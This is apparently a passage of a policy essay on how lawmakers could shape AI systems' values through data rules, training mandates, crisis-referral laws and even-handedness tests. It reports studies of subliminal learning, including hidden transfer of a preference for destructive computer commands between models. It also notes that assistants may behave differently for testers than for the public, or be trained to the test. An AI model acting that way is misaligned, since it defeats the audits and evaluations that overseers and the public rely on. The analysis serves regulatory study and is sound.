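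Developers could also get around a data rule by choosing when to add text. Good examples added only in the last 1 percent of pretraining made up less than 0.1 percent of all the text but achieved most of the benefit of adding them throughout. After post-training, the rate of bad choices was 15.2 percent with the late addition and 13.2 percent with examples throughout. A developer could therefore presumably offset a mandated balance with a small late addition of its own, so an inspector would need to know the order of the data as well as its content.

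These results should be treated with some caution. The models were small, each question offered only two actions, and the researchers could not afford to repeat the training runs. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned other dangers, so post-training aimed at the same behavior might have overridden more of the earlier effect. The questions were about deception and the pursuit of power, on which most people agree, so the results offer little guidance on whether a legislature could instill even-handedness about taxation in the same way.

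### When the text shows no sign of the trait

An inspector who reads a dataset can catch only what is visible in it. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and such text can pass on a trait without mentioning it, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence that referred to the trait and trained a "student" copy of the same model on the rest. The student named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

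Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found a similar effect in ordinary sentences in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Their teacher paraphrased statements about unrelated subjects such as microscopes, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral one. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested.

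Subliminal learning may depend on a particular training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied models with public weights and found the effect only with LoRA, a common money-saving technique that trains a small add-on to the weights. The effect disappeared when all the weights were retrained. It also depended on the standing instruction given to the model. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers under the instruction it had seen in training, but in only 12.9 percent with no instruction, close to the original model's 8.9 percent.

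A trait can nevertheless be present when a behavioral test finds nothing. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to pass a preference for owls through ten generations of models, each a fresh copy trained on numbers the previous one had generated. The share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6 percent in the first generation and 21.1 percent in the tenth. Without the usual standing instruction, the last generation never mentioned owls, yet measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift toward the trait. The researchers picked two of their three chains because much of their data survived filtering, so these rates may not be typical.

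Gisler, Nief, Vo and their colleagues all started with assistants that had already gone through ordinary post-training. The assistants acquired the trait afterward, so these experiments cannot show whether it would survive another round of post-training.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for destructive computer commands can pass from one model to another, as a harmless love of owls can. An AI auditor read 1,200 records that had already passed a keyword filter and removed one. Transfer did not fall after the audit. It averaged 41.8 percent over three training runs, up from 35.5 percent, but results varied so much between runs that the increase probably means little.

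Better tools may help inspectors. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that its method, STIFLE, can identify and prevent subliminal transfer without harming a model's performance on its task. The paper demonstrates STIFLE on animal preferences, and the method requires example datasets that already carry hidden traits.

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it, and a data rule could require both. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to consider "the origin of data", which a regulator could perhaps read to include the name of the model that wrote a synthetic text. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which model generated it. Lawmakers would still face a value judgment if the generating model were tested, since someone must first decide which traits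 to look for and how strong a trait must be before the model's output becomes unacceptable.

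## Rules that require a particular training method or response

A legislature could regulate how developers use training data rather than the data itself. It could require a named post-training method, such as training on human ratings, but this would determine almost nothing about a model's values. It could also require a specified reply in a specified situation, however the model was trained. California and New York now do this when a user of a companion chatbot (one that people use for company and conversation) expresses suicidal thoughts. Such a rule can settle quite firmly how a chatbot responds, but only in that situation.

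### The same method with opposite values

In preference training, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores and e is about 2.718. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn high scores.

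Suppose answer A tells the lone swimmer how to prepare for the cold lake, and answer B urges the swimmer not to go. Raters who put freedom first choose A, so A gets the higher score. If the developer keeps the same formula, software and number of raters but hires people who put safety first, and they reverse every choice, the scores swap and the assistant learns to discourage the swimmer.

A developer can also train a model on written principles instead of raters' judgments. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) shows that the developer can then train for a different value by changing little besides the document. The researchers used one procedure for 66 values, including "non-condescending engagement". For each value, they gave a language model a specification of that value alone and had it generate training material, which they filtered to 5,000 examples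 of users' questions with answers that followed the specification. They then fine-tuned models that had only been pretrained, which works out to about 313 weight updates per model. They used the same settings every time, so an inspector who checked only the method would have found no difference between the 66 procedures.

Changing the raters also has a measurable effect. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on feedback from different groups of people and scored the results for toxicity and emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback. White raters' feedback produced scores 0.046 higher than Black raters' feedback. Women's feedback lowered toxicity by 0.035 compared with men's. Chance alone would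 rarely produce such differences (the p-values ran from 0.001 to 0.010), but they are small, since even on a scale from 0 to 1 the largest would be about a twentieth of the range.

If a law required human raters but didn't specify which people to use, whoever hired the raters would therefore partly determine the outcome. Neither trait in the experiment is a political opinion, and the effect could be larger on a question such as abortion, where raters disagree more sharply.

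The legislature could write the principles and attach them to the act, in which case it would make its value choice in the principles rather than in the training method. Someone would still have to interpret them. In the 66-value experiment, a language model turned each specification into examples, and those examples in effect determined what "non-condescending" means when a user is about to make a dangerous mistake. Under a statute, the developer would presumably choose the model that writes the examples.

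### A statute written in 2022

Suppose a legislature had written the best-known method of 2022 into law:

> A developer shall collect human ratings of competing answers, train a separate model to predict those ratings, and use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers with high predicted ratings.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The clause describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using the ratings of about 40 contractors. In December 2022 the AI company Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model instead of a person judges which of two answers is less harmful according to written principles. In 2023 researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. By the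 end of 2024 OpenAI was training some models to recall its written safety rules and reason about them before answering. The 66-value experiment of 2026 used answers written by another model, with no ratings to predict.

None of these methods fully matches the clause. A developer bound by it would have had to keep paying for human ratings and training reward models, even if it found better ways to shape a model's behavior. The clause would also have favored a method that is hard for outsiders to check. Anyone can read a page of written principles and object to one of them, but the values in thousands of separate ratings are much harder to see.

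A more loosely worded rule would have stayed applicable for longer. A duty to "post-train the assistant to reflect human preferences" would arguably cover every method since 2022, but only because it prescribes so little. The legislature could instead let a regulator update the list of approved methods. That would keep the list current, but it would also give the regulator whatever influence over values comes with choosing the method.

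### How Congress came to require scrubbers

Methods change more slowly in heavy industry, so legislators can more easily prescribe them there, but the rules can still fail to achieve the intended result. In 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat. A utility could comply by burning low-sulfur coal, much of which came from western states, or by installing scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from exhaust gas.

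Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to require new plants to remove a percentage of the emissions that their coal would otherwise produce. The Environmental Protection Agency set the figure at 70 to 90 percent in 1979. Plants could not meet this requirement by buying cleaner coal, so the rule, though written as a performance standard, in practice prescribed a scrubber for every new plant, however clean its coal was.

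In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler traced the policy to an alliance between environmentalists and the producers of high-sulfur eastern coal, who risked losing customers to western mines. They argued that scrubbers would cost billions of dollars and could make the air dirtier in some places. Scrubbers made new plants more expensive, which gave utilities a reason to keep running old plants that the requirement did not cover.

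To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an old plant emits 5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million units of heat, a new plant burning low-sulfur coal emits 1.2, and a new plant with a scrubber emits 0.5. The plant with the scrubber emits 0.7 pounds less than the one burning low-sulfur coal. If the scrubber's cost leads the utility to run the old plant for one more year, the delay adds 3.8 pounds per million units of heat that year, which the scrubber would take more than five years to offset. Legislators could visit the new plant and see the required scrubber, but they would learn little from it about air quality.

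A training mandate could go wrong in the same way. If it applied only to models trained after a certain date and made training more expensive, developers might keep older assistants on the market longer, including ones that handled self-harm or politics badly. Companies that already used the required method, or that sold human rating services, would have a commercial reason to support the mandate whether or not it improved assistants' answers.

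A bare method rule does poorly on the three conditions for authorship. Legislators who pass one don't choose between freedom and safety, and they gain no more control over the swimmer's answer than they would by ordering the developer to reshuffle the training data. An inspector can usually confirm from training records that the developer used the method, but this checks only the procedure. Attaching principles to the act would satisfy the choice condition and give legislators some control, though the small effects in the rater experiment suggest that this control may be limited.

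### Crisis referrals in California and New York

A response rule specifies what a system must show the user in a given situation. New York's law on AI companions, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on November 5, 2025, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, followed in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) reproduces the text of Article 47. Both laws require a referral to a crisis service, but they differ in when the duty arises and how anyone can prove a breach.

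| | California, SB 243 | New York, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | Systems that remember past sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue |
| Trigger | The user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm | The system detects that a user has expressed suicidal ideation or self-harm |
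| Required act | Refer the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line | Refer the user to a crisis service, such as the 988 hotline |
| Proof | Published details of the operator's protocol, and a yearly count of referrals from July 2027 | No duty to publish or report |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

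The required act is easy to carry out because it need not depend on the model's weights. An operator (the company that offers the chatbot) can run a separate program that reads each message and displays a hotline number when it detects a crisis. If legislators later required the message to suggest calling a relative as well, operators could add that text without retraining the model.

Detecting when a referral is needed is much harder. A message can express suicidal thoughts without any of the usual words, and a detector that misses fewer cases usually raises more false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 1 million conversations in a year, and users express suicidal thoughts in 2,000 of them. A sensitive detector that catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest makes 11,880 referrals, of which 1,900 are warranted. A stricter detector that catches 70 percent and wrongly flags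 0.1 percent makes only 2,398 referrals but misses 600 of the 2,000. New York requires only "reasonable efforts", and neither statute specifies how many unneeded referrals to accept for one more warranted referral, which is a value choice about intrusion and safety.

California's yearly count of referrals wouldn't show which detector is better. The public would see 11,880 referrals from one operator and 2,398 from another, but couldn't tell whether the difference came from better detection, more false alarms or a more troubled set of users. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but gives no guidance on them, as Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out. An earlier draft of the bill would have counted how often an operator detected suicidal ideation and required regular third-party audits, but the final act dropped both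 provisions. A count of detections would also have left out the people the system missed.

Coverage also has gaps. New York's definition joins its three features with "and", so a chatbot that never asks unprompted questions about emotions may fall outside the law even if users regularly confide in it. California's definition looks broader, though it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

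### Where the reply ends and the protocol begins

Each statute requires more than the referral. Under SB 243, an operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol" for preventing suicidal or self-harm content from reaching them, and the protocol must include the referral. New York's law, whose official wording appears in the State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), likewise requires a protocol that includes detection and referral. The operator writes the rest of the protocol. AGORA files the New York law under "performance requirements", but the law sets no measured level of performance and mostly resembles management-based regulation.

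The distinction matters because a chatbot's other replies in a dangerous conversation may matter more than whether it gives a hotline number. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that his parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT gave him information about methods that he used. A referral would not by itself stop a chatbot from giving such information. SB 243 requires a protocol intended to prevent this, but the operator decides how to do so and whether the chatbot should keep talking, encourage the user to talk to a friend or end the conversation.

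The bill's drafters seem to have noticed part of this problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version describes a protocol for "addressing" suicidal ideation that a user expresses. The final text instead covers content the chatbot produces. It is unclear whether an operator with a sound protocol breaks the law when the protocol fails once and a user gets no referral, and courts may have to decide.

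California has since added SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, a more detailed law for children that leaves the protocol duty for all users in place. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a further crisis protocol for child users. If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or help the child connect directly to a crisis line. It may not choose to notify the parent if this would risk serious harm to the child. Whether a child's privacy should give way to a parent's knowledge is contested, and the legislature lets the operator decide within this limit. Most of these duties begin on July 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

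Adam's Law also requires independent audits, starting by January 2029 for existing chatbots. Operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor examines whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The public gets only a high-level summary.

The referral itself meets all three conditions reasonably well. Legislators chose to have the chatbot refer the user to a crisis service, even though some users would rather it just listened. Requiring a different message would change the reply. Any outsider can type a test message and see whether the number appears, though nobody outside the company can see how often the system fails in private conversations. The protocol around the referral meets the conditions of choice and control less well, because the operator makes most of the decisions in it.

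### Banning a response

New York went further in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026 (Legal 500, *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers chatbots well beyond those marketed as companions. The bill (New York State Senate, 2026) bars operators from giving minors features that produce listed outputs, including promotion of suicide, flattery, claims to have human emotions, and answers "framed as" the chatbot's "personal opinions", even if the user asked for an opinion.

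The rule on opinions directly prescribes a value. If a 16-year-old asks whether abortion is wrong, the chatbot may not give its own view, whereas a law mandating candor would require it to. But the rule controls how an answer is framed more than its content. A summary that gave one side four paragraphs and the other a single sentence might comply, as long as the chatbot did not present it as an opinion.

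Operators will also find this rule harder to follow than a duty to display a hotline number, because opinions and flattery are part of the text the model generates. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, says several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, she asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

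California's Adam's Law lists some of the same conduct, including excessive flattery and claims of sentience, but requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent it. An operator could comply even if its chatbot occasionally flattered a child. New York's definition covers a feature that generates a listed output "at any point" in an interaction. Read literally, it permits no flattering replies, and no developer can guarantee that a trained model will never produce one. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $25,000.

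## Writing an outcome standard for value-laden behavior

New York's ban on flattery specifies a result but gives developers no way to check before release whether they have achieved it. A performance standard has to include such a test. In heavy industry, regulators can often base the test on a physical quantity. Coglianese and his colleagues on the National Academies study give the example of pipelines, which can split at the seam under too much pressure. The US pipeline regulator sets a formula for the highest safe pressure, and designers can stay within that limit by changing the steel, the wall thickness or how the pipe is made. Political even-handedness has no comparable physical quantity, so whoever writes a standard for it also has to devise a way to measure it.

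A complete standard has seven parts: the behavior, the prompts, the scoring rule, the threshold, the test conditions, the tester and the consequence of failure. An even-handedness standard could deal with them in that order:

> 1. An assistant shall help people on opposing sides of a contested political question equally well.
> 2. The tester shall give the assistant 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics in national politics. The requests in a pair shall ask for the same kind of help from opposing sides.
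> 3. Graders shall fail a pair if the two answers are not similarly helpful or if the assistant refuses either request.
> 4. The assistant passes if no more than 5% of pairs fail.
> 5. The tester shall examine the assistant as the public receives it, with its standing instructions and filters.
> 6. A laboratory that the regulator appoints shall run the test.
> 7. A developer may not offer an assistant to the public until it passes.

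People who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about each line after the first, even though only the first reads like a statement of values.

### Two companies' tests

The numbers in the second line come from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which describes a test of the company's own assistant and four competitors. The researchers combined 150 topics with nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence or telling a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, also graded the answers. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical description of the test, the grader could judge the first answer better, the second better, or the two similarly helpful. Like any language model, the grader gave each possible reply a probability, and a pair of answers counted as even-handed if the probability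 of "similarly helpful" was above one half.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. The score doesn't measure which side a model favored, so a model that favored the left in all of its uneven pairs would score the same as one that had just as many uneven pairs but favored each side in half of them. Most people would call only the first model biased.

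OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an equally charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero.

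Anthropic has kept using its test. In the 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 and two other recent Claude models scored within about one percentage point of each other on even-handedness. But Sonnet 5's answers acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6's. A regulator using only the even-handedness measure would have seen almost no difference between these two models.

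### Equal help or no opinions

Anthropic's main score compares the help given to two users with opposing political views, while OpenAI checks for five faults, one of which is expressing any political opinion. The law could define "even-handed" either way, and an assistant can meet one definition while failing the other.

Suppose an assistant tells a supporter of gun control that it shares her view and writes her an excellent essay, then does the same for an opponent. It passes a test of equal help but fails a test for expressed opinions, because it presents a political opinion as its own in both answers. A second assistant never gives an opinion, but it writes three detailed paragraphs for the supporter and a few bullet points for the opponent, so it passes the test for expressed opinions and fails the test of equal help. A third assistant refuses to discuss politics, which passes both tests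 but helps neither person.

| Assistant | Equal help for opposing requests | No opinion of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with every user and helps each equally well | Pass | Fail |
| Gives no opinions but helps one side better | Fail | Pass |
| Refuses all political requests | Depends on how the test scores refusals | Pass |

The two measures protect different people, so neither is just a more accurate version of the other. Equal help mostly protects people who already hold a position and want help with it, while a ban on opinions protects people who have not made up their minds. For minors, New York chose something close to the second. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses another measure, scoring tone separately from helpfulness on pairs such as socialism and capitalism, because an assistant could write two equally useful essays and make only one sound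 admiring. Requiring answers in the political center would still involve a choice, since, as Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* argues, moderate opinions are political positions too.

How the standard counts refusals can decide whether a model passes. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7 percent of requests in Anthropic's test, the lowest rate of the three models compared. Under the draft standard, an assistant with that refusal rate would fail 9.4 percent of pairs if no two refusals fell in the same pair, even if all its other answers were perfect. If it always refused both requests in a pair or neither, it would fail 4.7 percent and just pass. If the standard instead counted two refusals as equal treatment, an assistant that never discusses politics would get a perfect score.

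One-sided refusals can greatly affect how even-handed a model appears. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models analyzed legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of the pairs, compared with at most 2.8 percent for the other models. When the researchers left out pairs with refusals or rejected premises, both Qwen models looked substantially more even-handed. Leaving those pairs out may be reasonable when measuring how well the models analyze disputes, but a citizen of the country whose case a model would not consider would probably want them counted.

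### Which questions, asked how

A test also needs a list of contested topics. Anthropic drew mainly on current American politics and gave every pair the same weight, so a topic that decides elections counts as much as one few voters think about. The company says an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion.

A dispute over a Washington Post test shows how much the questions and conditions can matter. In 2026 the newspaper put political questions to six models and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80 percent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. The newspaper had told the models to answer in at most 30 words at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong,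 repeated the experiment and removed these restrictions in stages.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published results | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Repeated without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Repeated without any of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

Models did the scoring in this replication, and its author was critical of the Post's method, but the code and data are public. To exclude fringe questions, the author kept only those on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. This removed a question about conquering territory for its resources. A legislature could adopt a similar rule, but the supporters of two parties would then decide what counts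 as contested. If enough of one party's voters came to favor conquest, assistants would have to help both sides of that argument equally well.

The scoring rule mattered just as much. When models rescored GPT-5.5's answers for any sign of preference, 72.6 percent leaned at least slightly left, although most of those answers also included serious consideration of right-leaning arguments. GPT-5.5's critics could therefore cite 72.6 percent, while its defenders could cite 15.8 percent.

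Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, found similar instability with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places respondents on economic and social scales. The study sampled 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other conditions for eight models. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but instruction phrasing, language and answer format each shifted the results significantly. A standard that fixed one combination would be easy to repeat but could misrepresent how the model behaves under the others, while averaging over many could hide a bias that only Spanish speakers, for instance, encounter.

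The draft applies its test to the finished product, which also affects who passes. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on potentially risky requests related to eating disorders. Without a system prompt, which is how other companies can receive the model, 97.10 percent of its answers were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own app, 99.55 percent were. If the standard required 99 percent, only the app would pass. Legislators would have to decide whether the developer or the company that builds a product on the model must close that gap.

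A low failure rate means little unless readers know which prompts it covers. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses in real use showed signs of political bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. An overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean 1 percent of political responses if one response in 100 were political, and 10 percent if one in 1,000 were. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI tested four chatbots, including ChatGPT, and found that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". The two figures are compatible because Forum AI looked only at election answers and counted more kinds of failure.

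The list of prompts also goes out of date when people use a model for something new. Coglianese and Crum think performance standards suit AI tools with narrow, well-defined functions. They describe a restaurant's ordering system that starts answering questions about allergies, where a mistake could kill someone. A test of how accurately the system takes orders would not cover its answers about allergies. A general-purpose assistant has far more uses that nobody listed.

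### The line, the grader and the penalty

Under a limit of 5 in 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 would have passed the 2025 test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one percentage point behind Opus, would have failed. Chance alone could explain a difference that small. An assistant whose true rate of even-handed pairs is exactly 95 percent would pass a test of 1,350 pairs only about half the time. To be 95 percent sure that no assistant below the standard passed, a legislature would have to require a score of about 96 percent. To be equally sure before failing a developer, it would set the line at about 94 percent. For scores between those two, the legislature has to decide whether the public or the developer should bear the risk of error.

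Graders add more uncertainty. On even-handedness, Anthropic's grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs, but human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 percent. Using a different human panel might therefore change the verdict on more than the 5 in 100 pairs the draft allows, although many of the changes would cancel out.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows how graders can apply the same written guide differently. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs that Claude rejected, in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The gap between the two graders was widest for Llama 4, so the choice of grader would have affected that model most.

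China already has numerical limits on AI output. The 2024 security requirements that limit harmful training data to 5 percent also call for testers to sample at least 1,000 answers, of which at least 90 percent must be acceptable. A service must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The second refusal limit prevents a developer from passing by refusing everything. A technical committee set these numbers, as it did for the data rules.

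Anthropic and OpenAI each designed their own test, ran it and used one of their own models as the main grader. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A developer that runs its own test can also change it. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic changed how the test handled answers in unusual formats, which slightly altered the scores of earlier models. The company disclosed the change, and nothing suggests it did so to improve a score, but under a statute even a small change could determine whether a model is legal. Having an independent laboratory run the test would remove this conflict of interest. Anthropic has published its prompts and grading instructions, which lets outsiders check them but also lets developers train for the test.

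The penalty should depend partly on how reliable the test is. Under the draft, a developer that misses the threshold by one pair cannot sell its assistant. If legislators think losing a useful assistant is worse than tolerating a slightly uneven one, they could instead require the developer to publish its score or pay a fine that rises with the number of failures.

### How many trials "never" would take

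Some outcomes seem too serious for a limit of 5 in 100. A legislature might want an assistant never to encourage suicide, for example, or never to tell voters the wrong election date. But testing can only put an upper limit on how often a trained model is likely to do something, so it can't establish that the model will never do it.

If an assistant fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When a test finds no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For small values it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 300 election-related requests that it should not fulfill, and the model responded harmlessly to all of them. If these were a random sample of such requests, the result would show with 95 percent confidence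 that the failure rate was below about 1 percent.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 trials if there is one failure. To have a good chance of passing, a developer would need a model much better than the standard. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would get through 30,000 trials without a failure only 5 percent of the time, and even one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would do so only 74 percent of the time.

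These figures assume that each trial provides new information. Testing 30,000 rewordings of the same 300 questions would provide little information about how the assistant answers a question that nobody thought to include. The grader must also be more reliable than the assistant. A grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000 would report about 30 failures in 30,000 trials of a perfect assistant. People could check each flagged answer by hand if the failure were as clear as a missing hotline number. But graders who disagree about even-handedness in 8 percent of pairs could not realistically verify a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

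An assistant that just met that rate could still fail 100,000 times in a billion responses. At New York's maximum of $25,000 per violation, the penalties would total $2.5 billion. Under an absolute ban, the developer can therefore pass every test the regulator could afford to run and still break the law. A legislature may want this, as when it makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products regardless of fault. But if it doesn't intend to punish every failure, whoever decides which cases to pursue sets an unstated tolerated failure rate.

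### When an agency picks the measure

If the statute contained only the first line of the draft, with "fairly" in place of "equally well", and told a regulator to design the test, the legislature would still have decided something, since any plausible test would exclude an assistant that campaigned for one party. But it would not have chosen between requiring equal help and banning opinions. A regulator that required equal help would allow the assistant that agrees with everyone and prohibit the one that gives no opinions but helps one side better. A regulator that banned opinions would do the reverse. Both could claim to be applying the act, and a successor could switch from one rule to the other without a vote in the legislature.

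The regulator decides that question, as the Commissioner does under the Approval Act. Outsiders can compare the assistant's score with the regulator's limit, but they can't tell from the act whether the regulator measured the right thing. President Trump's executive order on AI models uses the word "neutral", which also leaves open what to measure.

Legislators could still decide what the standard requires without writing 1,350 pairs of prompts. They would need to say whether fairness means equal help, no opinions or some combination, how to treat refusals, what makes a question contested, and who bears the risk of an uncertain result. The regulator could then choose the wording of the prompts, the number of trials and the graders, and update them as politics and models change. It would still need to publish the grading guide, since the disagreement over Llama 4 arose when both graders used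 the same guide.

A regulator short of time or expertise might adopt a test that a company has already built. Anthropic offers its test as a step toward a shared industry standard, but acknowledges that very different measures are possible and might give quite different results. The company chose the test's dimensions by looking for a "happy medium" between a test that misses subtle bias and one that no model could pass. If a regulator adopted that test unchanged, one developer would have decided what "fairly" means for its competitors as well as itself.

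## Why passing the test may not mean the purpose is met

An assistant can score 97 percent on an even-handedness test and still give its users slanted answers. The test may measure something other than what legislators cared about, the developer may have trained the assistant only for the tested topics, or the assistant may respond differently to testers than to the public. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) warns that performance standards can work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance, and adds that the case for such standards remains largely theoretical. Much of the practical evidence comes from regulating cars and buildings.

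### A measure that misses the value

The first American performance standard for air bags used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. Air bags designed to meet it protected many people, but they also killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor crashes, as Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. His *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, also in The Regulatory Review, describes an early standard for medicine containers that tested only whether children could open them. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, so they left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning.

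Regulators eventually fixed both standards by measuring more, adding dummies of other sizes and requiring containers that adults could open. A legislature could do the same for political even-handedness by scoring tone as well as helpfulness. Each new measure adds to the cost of testing, and someone has to decide which one takes priority when an assistant does well on one and badly on another. The correction can also come late, as it did for the container standard, which took years to change.

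Some measures can improve while the main danger stays the same. Coglianese and his colleagues on the National Academies study point out that offshore oil companies can reduce injuries from drilling and helicopter transport with little effect on the risk of an explosion. Similarly, an AI assistant could become more balanced about tax policy and remain just as likely to mislead voters during a disputed election count.

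A test is valid if its score is good evidence of the quality people want to know about. A test can be consistent without being valid. A questionnaire that makes a model choose between "agree" and "disagree" might produce the same score every week, yet reveal little about the long answers it gives users to open questions. The Political Compass scores that Chatterjee studied seem to depend partly on how the researcher asks the questions, and the repeat of the Washington Post test raises the same doubt about the newspaper's results.

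Before adopting a test, a regulator could put the same questions to several assistants in the form people normally use and check whether they rank in the same order as on the original test. This would require grading a second set of answers. If the order changed, the regulator would have good reason not to rely on the original test to decide which assistants the public can use.

A measure that misses the value damages the choice condition, because developers must satisfy the measure and not the value that legislators voted for.

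### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A standard can also be so general that nobody can tell in time whether a product meets it. In January 1993, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. The aim was to encourage innovation and efficiency, according to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*. Don Hunn, a former State Services Commissioner, investigated what followed. In extracts edited by Andrew Laxon for the New Zealand Herald, he described the act behind the code as a product of the laissez-faire philosophy of its time.

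According to Coglianese's Volkswagen essay, up to nearly 90,000 buildings turned out leaky and moldy. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a NZ$11.3 billion estimate of the financial liability and reports that earlier reviews had blamed the performance-based legislation.

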